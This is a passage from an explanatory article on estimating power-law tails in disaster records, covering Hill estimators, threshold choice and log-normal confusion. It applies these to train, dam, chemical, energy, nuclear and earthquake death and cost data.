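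Geist and Parsons conclude that a pure power law cannot be statistically ruled out using catalogues of natural hazards, even though physical limits on source size must exist. Historical data alone are often not enough to determine the size at which the curve begins to turn down, so they recommend also using physical theory about the source and how its effects spread.

### Drift with the threshold

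If a tail is a true power law, the estimate of α should stay roughly the same as the threshold rises. Analysts check this with a Hill plot, which shows the estimate against the threshold. Corral found that the estimate for historical epidemics rose from 0.34 to 0.45 when he raised the threshold from about 33,000 deaths to 360,000, and passed 1 at the highest thresholds.

Some of the drift in a small record can come from how the events are counted. If we set the threshold equal to the size of one event, that event adds 1 to n but nothing to the sum, because ln 1 is zero. The usual Hill plot therefore counts only the events above the threshold. The next table shows how much this matters when few events remain.

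| Threshold (deaths) | α, counting the event at the threshold | α, counting only larger events |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 45 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 80 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The middle column could suggest that the tail steepens until the mean is finite, but the right-hand column has no trend. Its steadiness is partly luck, since the last entry rests on a single disaster. The epidemic data have larger counts (43 events at the lower threshold and 21 at the higher one), so this effect could explain only a small part of the rise.

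When the drift is real, the analyst has to compromise on the threshold. A low threshold keeps more events and gives a smaller standard error, but it may include events that do not belong to the tail. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) describes this choice for six years of power cuts at an American utility, measuring each event by the number of lines that failed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule favoured a threshold of 20 outages, and 16 was almost as good, but Ahmad and Dobson chose 10 because a higher threshold would have made their statistics too noisy when they split the events by cause or season.

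*Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) compares many methods for choosing the threshold and finds some promising but no clear winner. Requiring between 20 and 1,000 events above the threshold generally made the results less variable, but it biased the estimate of ξ when ξ was above 0.5. This bias is awkward for disaster records because ξ is above 0.5 for every power law with α below 2. The paper also advises against concentrating on the limiting value of ξ, which can describe a finite sample poorly.

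### One disaster and a few wrong numbers

In the invented record, the largest disaster caused 80% of the deaths but contributes only 32% of the sum of logarithms (5.70 of 18.06). This is why α is easier to estimate than the mean. Ahmad and Dobson calculate that an index based on the logarithms of event sizes needs about 200 large events for a relative standard error of 10%. The same index without logarithms would need about 1,090, even with an upper limit on the size of a blackout.

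The disaster with 3,000 deaths still contributes a third of the sum, which is a large share for one event. Without it, the other nine would give α = 9/12.36, or 0.73, with a standard error of 0.24. That is statistically compatible with the estimate of 0.55 from all ten. But the implied wait for a million-death event rises from about 2,900 to about 24,000 years, because the small difference in slope applies over five tenfold steps, from 10 deaths to a million.

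An error in the death toll of a large event distorts the fit less than omitting the event. If the largest disaster had killed 6,000 people instead of 3,000, α would be 0.53. Some tolls are far less certain than that. A table of costly disasters that Downey uses in *The Long Tail of Disaster* lists 4,000 to 200,000 deaths for Chernobyl, a factor of 50. Multiplying the largest invented toll by 50 lowers α to 0.46 and the wait to about 940 years. An error that multiplies every toll by the same factor does not change α if the threshold is multiplied by that factor too.

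Omitting small disasters can distort the fit more than a wrong death toll for the largest. Suppose the five omitted disasters from the first section had 10, 11, 13, 15 and 18 deaths. Adding them brings the count to 15 but increases the sum of logarithms only from 18.06 to 19.41, so α rises to 0.77. The implied wait for a million-death event becomes about 24,000 years, the same as when the worst disaster on record is removed.

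The estimators also assume that events are independent, but disasters often come in clusters, such as aftershocks or successive waves of an epidemic. According to *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis*, this correlation has little effect on the choice of threshold but causes a large bias in return levels (the sizes that events exceed on average once in a given number of years) if the analyst ignores it.

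### Mixed causes and mixed periods

A single α describes a record well only if the events share a process, which the power cuts do not. Ahmad and Dobson estimate α = 1.3 for all 558 events with ten or more outages, then separate the events by main cause.

| Main cause | Events in six years | α |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 280 | 1.03 |
| Weather | 29 | 0.50 |
| Other | 249 | 2.51 |

The value of 1.3 describes none of these groups. It mostly reflects the small and medium events, which outnumber the rest, while the frequency of the largest events depends on the group with the flattest curve. If the three separate fits remain valid up to 1,000 outages, they imply a combined total of about 0.9 events of that size a year, compared with 0.23 from the single fit. Above roughly 740 outages, weather events would be more frequent than tree events, even though they make up only 5% of the sample. The weather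 estimate comes from only 29 events. Its standard error of about 0.08 is small enough to separate it from the other two groups, but is valid only if the power law is the right model. Splitting the events by season made much less difference, with α = 1.36 in summer and 1.23 in the rest of the year.

Mixing data from different periods, such as medieval and modern epidemics, has a similar effect, and Corral doubts that we can learn much about the present from the resulting statistics. Shortening the record makes it more uniform but leaves fewer events, so the standard error grows.

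A mixture of distributions can also have a heavier tail than any of its parts. Downey fitted a log-normal to the costs of 125 of the world's most expensive disasters. It fitted most of the curve well, but for a list of that length the model predicts only about 0.4 disasters costing $340 billion or more, and there were three. Student's *t*-distribution, fitted to the logarithms of the costs, matched the whole curve, including the tail. Such a distribution arises from combining log-normals with different spreads, as would naturally happen when hurricanes, earthquakes and nuclear accidents are listed together. This fit should not be extended far beyond the data, however, because its tail eventually becomes flatter than any power law, which makes its mean infinite whatever the fitted values.

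### Why a log-normal can pass for a power law

The Hill estimator cannot identify a thin tail, because its estimates of α and ξ are positive whatever distribution produced the data. Every event above the threshold u has a positive ln(x/u), and the estimates are based on the average of these values. Corral stresses that a positive ξ from this method is therefore no evidence of a power-law tail.

The Hill estimator can indicate a heavy tail in data that don't have one. Suppose that deaths above a threshold of 10 follow an exponential distribution, with events exceeding the threshold by 100 deaths on average. The mean is then 110 deaths, and a million-death event is practically impossible. Yet with a large sample, the Hill estimator gives α = 0.50, which suggests an infinite mean. With 1,000 events, the standard error would be only 0.016, but it measures how much α would vary if the power law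 were true, so it can't show whether the power law is true. Raising the threshold would expose the mistake, since the estimate rises to 1.7 at 100 deaths and about 11 at 1,000.

A log-normal is harder to detect because the drift is slower. For the log-normal from the first section, with a median of 10 deaths and a standard deviation of one factor of ten, Corral's formula gives the following Hill estimates in large samples.

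| Threshold (deaths) | Hill estimate of α |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 3.6 |

The true limiting ξ is zero, which would mean an infinite α, but the estimated α is only 3.6 even at a threshold of a billion deaths, and no disaster record could extend that far. With 20 events above 100 deaths, the standard error would be about 0.18, and most of the rise between neighbouring thresholds would be indistinguishable from noise.

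The same log-normal is a plausible model for the ten invented disasters. They are only about 1.7 times as probable under the best-fitting power law as under this log-normal, which is too small a difference to choose between the two. Yet if both models have 0.2 events a year above 10 deaths, the power law implies a million-death event every 2,900 years, and the log-normal implies one every 8.7 million years. Clauset and colleagues warn more generally that distributions which are indistinguishable within the data can lead to enormously different conclusions when extended to rare, large events.

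Restricting the fit to the largest events does not resolve the ambiguity between a power law and a log-normal distribution. In every log-normal record Corral simulated, the standard test accepted a power law for the largest events, and the number of events included in that fit ranged from 3 to 68 out of 72. More data would help, as would a theory of how the events grow. Clauset and colleagues likewise say that tests can reject particular hypotheses, but researchers must use other knowledge to decide which hypotheses are reasonable.

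### What newer estimators improve

Recent work on estimating α mostly addresses bias, the choice of threshold, and the consequences of overestimating it. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026) addresses the bias that arises because real tails approach a power law only gradually. The bias of the Hill estimator grows quickly as the analyst lowers the threshold to include more events. The new estimator corrects for the expected departure from a power law, so it tends to work over a wider range of thresholds and the analyst can use more of the record.

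The correction requires assuming how quickly the tail approaches a power law. The paper sets this rate to a standard value because estimating it would add too much noise. In its simulations, the reduction in variance often outweighed the bias from a wrong value. But the method assumes that the tail is a power law in the limit, so it can't be used to choose between a power law and a log-normal.

Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, treat overestimating α as the more serious error because it makes rare disasters look rarer than they are. They construct estimators whose probability of exceeding the true α falls at a controlled exponential rate as the number of events used grows. A simple rescaling of the Hill estimator best balances this protection against the bias it introduces, among estimators that use the same largest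 events and do not depend on the units of measurement.

For an exact power law, the ordinary Hill estimate from ten events is too high 54% of the time. Multiplying the estimate by 0.54 reduces that chance to 5%. For the ten disasters, this gives α = 0.30 and shortens the implied wait for a million-death event from 2,900 years to about 160. This cautious figure suits someone who would rather overbuild a dam than underbuild it, but it is not a best estimate. The extra caution comes from the small sample, not from anything known about the hazard.

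In *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records*, Alcalde, Gouet and colleagues (2026) use each event that exceeds a fixed fraction of the largest one so far, instead of the set of largest values used in a Hill estimate. If the fraction is a tenth and the worst disaster so far killed 3,000 people, the next disaster counts if it kills more than 300. Their estimate changes smoothly as new events arrive, whereas a new event can abruptly change the set of values behind a Hill estimate. In simulations, the method was about as accurate as Hill's but needed far fewer full measurements.

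That saving matters most when measuring an item destroys it, as in tests of materials. For disasters, somebody has usually counted the deaths already, so there is less reason to discard events. Of 100 events from a power law with α = 0.7, only about 18 would meet the one-tenth rule on average. Smooth updating could still help an agency that revises its F-N curve every year, as long as the agency does not assume that a stable estimate is accurate.

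## What do records of transport, dam, energy and nuclear accidents show?

British railways have an unusually complete accident record, and its F-N curve has a slope somewhat steeper than −1. The Health and Safety Executive's curves for British transport end in 2001, but Evans has since extended the railway record to 2019. The table shows the curve for his main list, which covers fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns.

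| Deaths (N) | Accidents with N or more deaths | F(N), per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.094 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.057 |
| 49 | 1 | 0.019 |

The last row is the 1967 derailment at Hither Green in London. A straight line from the first point to the last has a slope of −1.13. For the 18 accidents with five or more deaths, the Hill estimator gives α = 1.5, with a standard error of 0.35. This suggests that α is above 1, but a value slightly below 1 is still possible.

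The Health and Safety Executive wanted its report to identify the accidents that would have been prevented by Automatic Train Protection, which brakes a train that is about to pass a red signal or is going too fast. In Evans's newer list, 32 of the 81 accidents were preventable by this system, and they caused 124 of the 321 deaths. Without them, F(1) would fall by 40% but F(10) by only a fifth, because one of the five deadliest accidents was preventable. The right-hand end of the curve would stay at 49 deaths.

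That one accident was the collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in October 1999, which killed 31 people. It happened after Evans (2000), in *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways*, had finished analysing the years 1967 to 1997 but before the paper appeared. It was by far the most severe British accident involving modern rolling stock. The 15 fatal accidents with such trains up to 1997 had killed 2.5 people on average and 13 at most. Including Ladbroke Grove raises the average to 4.3.

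### Why vehicle accidents have steep curves

A vehicle holds a limited number of people, which bends the curve down at the right. Suppose that deaths follow a power law up to a limit H, with no events beyond it. The frequency is then proportional to N^(−α) − H^(−α), and the slope at N deaths is

−α / (1 − (N/H)^α)

For an aircraft with 300 people on board and α = 1, the slope is −1.1 at 30 deaths, −2 at 150 and −10 at 270. An analyst who fitted a line only to the small accidents would predict far too many large ones. A real curve combines accidents involving vehicles of many sizes, so it bends more gradually.

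British train crashes have not killed enough people to reach this bend. A busy commuter train carries several hundred people, and even the Hither Green crash killed only 49. The effect is much clearer in Evans's second list, of 196 fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles from 1967 to 2019. Only two of them killed ten or more people, and a line from the first point on their F-N curve to the last (11 deaths) has a slope of −2.2.

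In 187 of these collisions, nobody on the train died, and the worst of them killed five people, about as many as a car holds. The four deadliest collisions on the list, with 6 to 11 deaths, all killed people on the train. So the curve is shaped by how many people a car holds for most collisions, and by how many a train holds for the few that also wreck the train.

### When the surrounding population sets the limit

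When a dam fails, most of the victims are people who live downstream. The population in the flood's path limits the death toll, and it can range from nobody to a whole city depending on the dam.

This makes it difficult to decide what to divide the number of failures by. Dam engineers often give the frequency of failures per dam-year, meaning one dam operating for one year. McCann, who updated an F-N curve that Robert Whitman published in 1978, points out that only dams upstream of large populations can kill 1,000 people, so the frequency of such disasters depends on how many dam-years belong to those dams.

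An invented example shows how much the choice of dam-years can change the slope. Suppose a country has accumulated 500,000 dam-years, with 20 failures that killed ten or more people and one that killed 1,000 or more. Dividing both counts by 500,000 gives a slope of −0.65 between 10 and 1,000 deaths. Now suppose half the dam-years belong to dams with at least ten people downstream, and 5% to dams with at least 1,000. Dividing each count by the relevant dam-years gives frequencies of 1 in 12,500 and 1 in 25,000, and a slope of −0.15. The first curve describes the average dam, but the second is more useful to a town below a large dam. No single dam has the second curve, however, because each point refers to a different group of dams.

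McCann also estimates confidence intervals for the curve to reflect the short record and conflicting death tolls for several major failures. The number of people downstream of the dams is uncertain too, and changes as towns grow.

Chemical accidents also kill people outside the site. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, compiled a list of 293 industrial accidents between 1945 and 1986 that each killed at least five people and involved a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud from a hazardous material. The list excludes mining accidents. The deadliest accident was the 1984 gas release at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed 3,849 people. A line from the first point of the curve to the Bhopal point has a slope of −0.85. The same crude method gives −1.27 for British train accidents with five or more deaths.

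The ten worst industrial accidents caused 63% of the deaths. Bhopal and the 1982 fuel truck crash in Afghanistan's Salang Tunnel, which killed 2,700 people, together caused 44%. Without these two, the average falls from 51 deaths per accident to 29. Although the Salang crash was a road accident, its death toll depended on how many people were in the tunnel when the fuel caught fire, not on the number of seats in the truck.

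### Energy accidents and the Banqiao dam

The largest collection of energy accidents is ENSAD, the Energy-related Severe Accident Database of the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. It covers whole energy chains, so a coal mine explosion counts towards coal power and a tanker fire counts towards oil. Researchers usually draw its F-N curves from accidents with at least five immediate deaths, and they divide the frequency by the electricity produced in gigawatt-years. One gigawatt-year is roughly the output of a large power station running all year.

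*Severe Accidents in the Energy Sector* (Hirschberg, Spiekerman and Dones, 1998) was the first edition of the ENSAD report, and the Paul Scherrer Institute has since extended the data to 2020. Chinese coal mining has been the most difficult part of the record. The institute's *Risk Indicators*, which covers 1970 to 2005, had complete Chinese data only for 1994 to 1999. Spada, Burgherr and Hirschberg analyse Chinese coal separately because accidents before 1994 were heavily under-reported. They also fit separate distributions to the frequency and severity of accidents, which lets them show the uncertainty in each.

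ENSAD lists 1,870 accidents with five or more deaths from 1969 to 2000, and 81,258 deaths in total. Almost a third of those deaths, 26,000 in ENSAD's count, happened after a typhoon caused the Banqiao dam and others nearby to fail in Henan province, China, in August 1975. Estimates that include deaths from the famine and disease afterwards are much higher, and 171,000 is a common figure. The next deadliest energy accidents in the database killed a few thousand people each.

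| Treatment of Banqiao | Average deaths per accident | Slope from first point to last |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 30 | −1.1 to −1.2 |
| 26,000 deaths | 43 | −0.88 |
| 171,000 deaths | 121 | −0.72 |

One disaster can therefore move this crude slope from one side of −1 to the other. Including or excluding Banqiao would hardly change a Hill estimate from all 1,870 accidents, since it would contribute less than 1% of the sum of logarithms. But dam failures are a small minority of the accidents in ENSAD, so that estimate would be of little use for judging how often a dam might kill 26,000 people.

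Banqiao also affects comparisons between countries. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had about 23 deaths per accident in this period, compared with 49 elsewhere. Without Banqiao, the second figure falls to 31, so much of the apparent difference in severity comes from that one disaster.

### Nuclear accidents measured in dollars

Few nuclear accidents have caused many immediate deaths, and later cancer deaths are difficult to attribute to radiation. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, therefore measured severity by financial cost. Their exponents are not directly comparable with the slopes for trains, dams or chemical plants, which describe deaths.

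Their preprint lists 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014. Accidents anywhere in the nuclear fuel cycle, including mines, enrichment plants and transport, qualified if they were unintentional and caused at least one death or $50,000 in property damage. Each accident's cost includes damage, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost production, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death, all in 2013 dollars.

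Deaths make up little of the total cost of the largest accidents. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at $166 billion and report at least 573 deaths from the evacuation. At $6 million each, those deaths account for about 2% of the cost. A curve based on deaths rather than cost could rank the same accidents in a very different order.

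Wheatley and colleagues fitted the tail only to accidents costing at least $20 million, because many smaller ones went unreported. The distribution of costs seemed to change around 1980, soon after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. The 44 earlier accidents had a median cost of $283 million and a curve that fell off roughly exponentially. The 59 later accidents had a median of $77 million but a much heavier tail, with α of about 0.55. The estimate of α stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 for thresholds from $20 million to $1 billion, which is consistent with a power law.

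The 2016 summary expands the dataset to 216 events, of which 104 cost at least $20 million. The preprint already included 103 of that size, so nearly all the added events were too small to affect the fit.

In the published version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) find that nuclear accidents became rarer after Chernobyl, as Sornette and colleagues had found with older data. They estimate about 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide. They give a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, depending on the model. In the preprint, the figure was 50 years.

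Uncertainty in α alone can produce a range this wide. With one accident a year costing more than $20 million, a power law gives a 50% chance of a $166 billion accident within 63 years if α is 0.5 and within 156 years if α is 0.6. These two values of α differ by less than two standard errors for a sample of 59 accidents.

With an α of 0.55, the expected cost also depends mostly on the largest accidents. If no accident could cost more than Fukushima, the preprint's estimate of the expected cost is $1.5 billion a year, with a standard deviation of $8 billion. Raising the limit tenfold increases the estimate to about $5.5 billion (a plain power law with α = 0.55 would give about $4 billion). Wheatley and colleagues see no sign of a limit in the data, and they point out that an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

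### Are the largest accidents "dragon kings"?

Sornette uses the term "dragon king" for an event so large that it does not belong to the same distribution as the smaller ones. The idea is that some mechanism, such as a cascade of failures, amplifies an accident once it passes a certain size. On an F-N curve, dragon kings lie above the straight line through the smaller events. If they exist, extending that line underestimates how often the largest disasters happen.

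The best evidence comes from radiation rather than cost. The preprint has measurements for 33 accidents on the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, where each step up means ten times as much radiation released. Four of them (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, a Soviet accident in 1957) lie between 7 and 8. The others are all at 5 or below, so each of these four released at least 100 times as much radiation as any of the others.

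Wheatley and colleagues used the 15 accidents above 3.5 on the scale, where the record seemed complete, to test whether the gap was due to chance. They compared a single power law for the radiation released with a mixture that has a separate bell curve, on the logarithmic scale, for the largest accidents. The mixture fitted significantly better (p = 0.04), and under it each of the four largest accidents had at least a 94% probability of belonging to the separate group.

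This is suggestive, but 15 accidents are very few. Wheatley and colleagues also chose a bell curve because the four accidents formed a tight cluster, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The standard way of calculating it is also only approximate for mixtures. Another possible explanation for the cluster is that a reactor contains a finite amount of radioactive material, so the worst releases could pile up near an upper limit.

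The evidence from costs is weaker. Wheatley and colleagues tested the three costliest accidents since 1980 (Fukushima, Chernobyl and Tsuruga, Japan) and found p-values around 0.1 for a wide range of thresholds. The estimate of α from the five costliest accidents was 0.4, with a standard error of 0.19, which is compatible with 0.55. They themselves observe in the preprint that the largest accidents seem to continue along a straight line.

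*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) nevertheless concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, because both radiation and cost show outliers and the two are related. It notes that the curve for the top 20 bends downwards, which makes the outlier tests less powerful. The 2016 summary describes the dragon kings as statistically significant in both measures, but the preprint's figures hardly support this for costs.

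Estimates of extreme losses depend heavily on the assumed accident rate and the shape of the tail. With a low accident rate and no dragon kings, the preprint gives a 1% chance each year of at least $54 billion in damage. With a higher rate and a flatter tail above $1.1 billion, it gives the same chance of at least $332 billion.

### Objections to the nuclear data

The costs of the largest accidents are uncertain. In the preprint, Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of all damage, and Chernobyl cost roughly $30 billion. Together they cost about 2.4 times as much as all the other accidents. In the published version, which has nearly the same number of events, they cost almost five times as much as the rest. If the other estimates stayed about the same, the estimate for Chernobyl must have risen to more than $200 billion.

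A change that large moves α by only about 0.01, but it greatly affects the average cost and whether Chernobyl looks like an outlier. The largest accident's share of the total is also weak evidence about the shape of the tail. Under a power law with α = 0.55, that share would typically be about 45%, so the preprint's 60% is not especially surprising.

Selection could also have affected the list. Wheatley and colleagues searched academic papers, company filings, press releases and English-language newspapers for words such as "meltdown" and "spill". This method probably finds expensive accidents in open countries more easily than cheaper ones in closed countries. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the industry reported more small accidents after Three Mile Island. Better reporting would lower the median cost even if the hazard stayed the same, so it could explain part of the change around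 1980.

It is also unclear whether the tail became heavier. If α had been 0.55 in the earlier period too, the costliest of its 44 accidents would typically have cost about $19 billion, compared with around $11 billion for Three Mile Island. The absence of an earlier accident as costly as Chernobyl is therefore weak evidence for a thinner tail. However, the earlier accidents' median cost of $283 million is hard to reconcile with the later power law, which would give a median of $71 million.

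Some nuclear experts reject the whole approach. They argue that the accidents do not share one distribution, because every reactor is different and the industry changes its designs and procedures after each major accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns even though people and firms also learn from accidents. They also found no significant difference in the distribution of costs between the 1980s and later years, but with so few accidents they could have detected only a large change. The estimates exclude any improvements made since Fukushima and describe mostly older reactor designs.

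### Comparing records with models

For ENSAD's comparisons, Burgherr (2005) drew the curves for coal, oil, gas and hydropower from past accidents, while the nuclear curve comes from probabilistic safety assessment. Readers may not notice this difference when all the curves appear on one graph.

The modelled curves extend to frequencies far too low for historical records to check. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Consequences of accidents in the energy sector* (2020) plots curves for French and Swiss reactors on an axis that extends down to one event in a trillion gigawatt-years. With 388 reactors of about one gigawatt each, even an event expected once in a million gigawatt-years would happen only about once in 2,600 years. Models can also produce curves for reactors with little or no operating history. The Paul Scherrer Institute has calculated them for three advanced designs at sites in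 Finland, the United States and China.

According to the 2016 summary by Wheatley and colleagues, modelled nuclear curves always bend downwards, unlike the heavy tail in the cost record. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing deaths with dollars, and another part comes from the scope of the models. Specialists in safety assessment say that many assessments cover only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant, so they leave out events such as the tsunami at Fukushima. The same caution applies to Sornette and colleagues' comparison of the record with WASH-1400, the American reactor safety study of 1975. A gap between model and record may therefore come from missing scenarios, even if the calculations for the included ones are sound.

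Researchers can get more data by studying precursors, events that could have led to a serious accident if further safeguards had failed. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* contains 1,250 nuclear events selected for their safety significance. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) combines a large precursor database with general-purpose safety models. This should improve estimates of how often serious accidents happen, but it helps less with the tail of the cost distribution, because researchers cannot observe what a near miss would have cost had it become an accident.

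For British trains, the industry's Safety Risk Model gives a higher estimate of deaths than Evans derives from the accident record. The model's estimate was 2.6 times Evans's in 2001, 1.4 times in 2008 and 2.6 times again by 2016. Between 2008 and 2016, the model's estimate fell only from 2.7 to 2.3 deaths a year, while Evans's fell from 2.0 to 0.9 because no fatal accidents occurred.

Even Evans's fitted trend implies about three fatal collisions, derailments or overruns from 2008 to 2019. None occurred, which had about a 5% chance under that trend, so the frequency of these accidents may have fallen faster than either method assumed. But twelve years without one provide little evidence about how often a very deadly crash would happen. The next one was in August 2020, when a derailment at Carmont in Scotland killed three people.

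## What do records of earthquakes and other natural disasters show?

The death toll is often the only recorded measure of an accident's size. For earthquakes, seismologists also measure how strongly the ground moved, so they can compare the frequency curve for earthquake size with the curve for deaths.

The curve for the earthquakes follows the Gutenberg–Richter law,

log(number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more) = a − bM

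where a sets the overall rate and b is close to 1 in most regions. Earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more are then ten times rarer than those of magnitude 6 or more. Gutenberg and Richter published the law in 1944, although *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that many authors credit a 1939 paper by Ishimoto and Iida.

Magnitude is itself a logarithm, so the law describes a power law. One step in magnitude means ten times the wave amplitude and about 32 times the seismic moment, which is roughly proportional to the energy released. If b is 1, a 32-fold increase in moment divides the frequency by 10, and α is 1/1.5, or 0.67. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) gives the same slope for a large seismic region such as California. (*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* lists a density exponent of about 2 for earthquake energy, which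 would make α equal to 1. With b = 1, that value fits wave amplitude, not energy.)

### From shaking to deaths

An earthquake's energy is a poor predictor of its death toll. The US Geological Survey recorded 25 earthquakes in 1995 with a higher magnitude than the one that struck Kobe, Japan. The Kobe earthquake killed 6,308 people, while all other earthquakes that year killed about 2,000 in total.

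Loss models account for this by counting the people exposed. GeoKB, an online catalogue of geoscience publications, describes the method behind PAGER, a USGS system for estimating losses soon after an earthquake. The model multiplies the number of people exposed at each level of shaking by a fatality rate for that level, then adds up the results. The rate rises with the shaking, and the modellers fit it separately for each country or region, using deaths from 1973 to 2007.

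Suppose an earthquake exposes 500,000 people to moderate shaking that kills one in 100,000, and 50,000 people to severe shaking that kills one in 100. The model gives 5 + 500 = 505 deaths. If sturdier buildings cut both rates by a factor of 50, the same earthquake kills about ten people.

The slope of the curve for deaths need not match the slope for energy. If deaths grew as the seismic moment to the power k, α for deaths would be 0.67/k. The area of a fault rupture grows roughly as the moment to the power 2/3. If the area of severe shaking grew at the same rate and people were spread evenly across the land, α for deaths would be about 1. Most published estimates are lower. This is plausible because people cluster in towns and cities, so a small shift in an earthquake's location can change the death toll a hundredfold.

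### Earthquakes in eight countries

Nishenko and Barton fitted lines to twentieth-century earthquake deaths in China, Japan, Italy, Iran, Peru, Turkey, Chile and India. The slopes correspond to α between 0.25 (Italy and Chile) and 0.46 (Peru), which makes the curves very flat. At α = 0.3, an earthquake with at least 10,000 deaths is only about eight times rarer than one with at least ten, and each tenfold band of death tolls contributes five times as many deaths as the band below it.

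The lines were fitted by least squares to cumulative counts, so the high R² values reported for three of the countries (0.92 to 0.98) are weak evidence for a power law. The lines also cover only the straight middle part of each curve, so they provide little information about the largest events.

The curves for Iran and Turkey drop abruptly between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Nishenko and Barton suggest that earthquakes there often reach the largest toll possible, because mud-brick and rubble houses collapse easily. The 1968 earthquake in Iran destroyed every building in the village of Dasht-e Bayaz and killed 74% of the inhabitants. But losses in one village are weak evidence of a limit for a whole country, and Geist and Parsons's simulations produced similar drops by chance in short catalogues. The earthquake of February 2023 killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, so any limit there must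 be at least that high.

The same change in slope can also have different causes. Between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the curves for Italy and China both became flatter, with α falling from about 0.4 to 0.26 in Italy and from 0.42 to about 0.3 in China. Italy had fewer small disasters in the twentieth century and about as many large ones, while China had more large ones, so only China's record became deadlier. In Japan α hardly changed (0.31 and about 0.35), but most of the largest disasters were smaller in the twentieth century.

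Nishenko and Barton ask whether governments should try to prevent small disasters, which would flatten the curve, or large ones, which would steepen it. If α is near 0.3, preventing only small ones would save few lives.

### Testing the return periods

Nishenko and Barton used their lines to estimate how often each country would have an earthquake that killed at least 10,000 people. We can test those estimates against 30 years of later records, from 1995 to 2024.

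| Country | Estimated return period (years) | Expected in 30 years | Observed, 1995–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 11 | 2.7 | 1 (Bam, 2003) |
| Turkey | 12 | 2.5 | 2 (İzmit, 1999; Kahramanmaraş, 2023) |
| China | 13 | 2.3 | 1 (Sichuan, 2008) |
| Japan | 29 | 1.0 | 1 (Tōhoku, 2011) |
| Italy | 33 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Peru | 33 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Chile | 40 | 0.8 | 0 |
| India | 40 | 0.8 | 2 (Gujarat, 2001; Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004) |
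| Total | | 11.9 | 7 |

If the estimates were right and the earthquakes independent, there would be about a 9% chance of seven or fewer. The count for India includes the 2004 tsunami, caused by an earthquake off Sumatra, because Nishenko and Barton counted tsunami deaths. Without it the total is six, and the chance of a total that low is 5%. The estimates were probably somewhat too high, though probably by no more than a factor of two or three.

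Better buildings may explain part of the shortfall, and the choice of countries probably contributed too. Nishenko and Barton selected these eight because most of the century's earthquake deaths had occurred there, and places chosen for an unusually bad record tend to do better afterwards. The earthquakes of 2004, 2005 and 2010 killed tens of thousands of people or more in Indonesia, Pakistan and Haiti, none of which was on the list.

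### Hurricanes and tornadoes in the United States

Nishenko and Barton also estimated α for disasters in the United States, at 0.4 to 0.6 for earthquakes and hurricanes and 1.3 to 1.4 for floods and tornadoes. Floods and tornadoes are more frequent but have steeper curves, so the ranking of the hazards by frequency depends on the death toll considered.

| Disaster | Return period, 10 or more deaths | Return period, 1,000 or more deaths |
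|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 0.3 years | 167 years |
| Floods | 0.5 years | 250 years |
| Hurricanes | 2 years | 16 years |
| Earthquakes | 9 years | 67 years |

Nishenko and Barton read the graph as showing that floods and tornadoes are more frequent than hurricanes below about 100 deaths and less frequent above that. The rounded return periods in the table give slightly lower crossover points, at about 50 deaths for floods and 80 for tornadoes.

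The difference in slope also affects where a prevention programme can save the most lives. At the slopes implied by the table, each tenfold band of hurricane deaths adds about 3.5 times as much to the expected toll as the band below, while each band of flood deaths adds less than half as much as the band below. Nishenko and Barton mention the size of the damaged area and the speed of onset as possible reasons for the contrast between the two groups, but do not test them.

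The estimates for 1,000 deaths are consistent with the record so far, although the test is weak. The table implies 1.9 such hurricanes in 30 years. Between 1995 and 2024 the United States had Katrina in 2005 and, if the count includes Puerto Rico and uses the official estimate of about 3,000 excess deaths, Maria in 2017. No American earthquake, flood or tornado killed 1,000 people in that period, which fits the table because it implies fewer than one such event for the three hazards combined.

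### Worldwide records and missing disasters

Worldwide data provide more events. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* used maximum likelihood to fit power laws to EM-DAT's records from 1900 to 2013. The results below are the density exponents minus 1.

| Type of disaster | Threshold (deaths) | α |
|---|---|---|
| All disasters | 5,000 | 0.48 ± 0.03 |
| Earthquakes | 1,000 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |
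| Wildfires | 50 | 0.51 ± 0.01 |
| Storms | 100 | 0.65 ± 0.03 |
| Miscellaneous accidents | 100 | 0.81 ± 0.12 |

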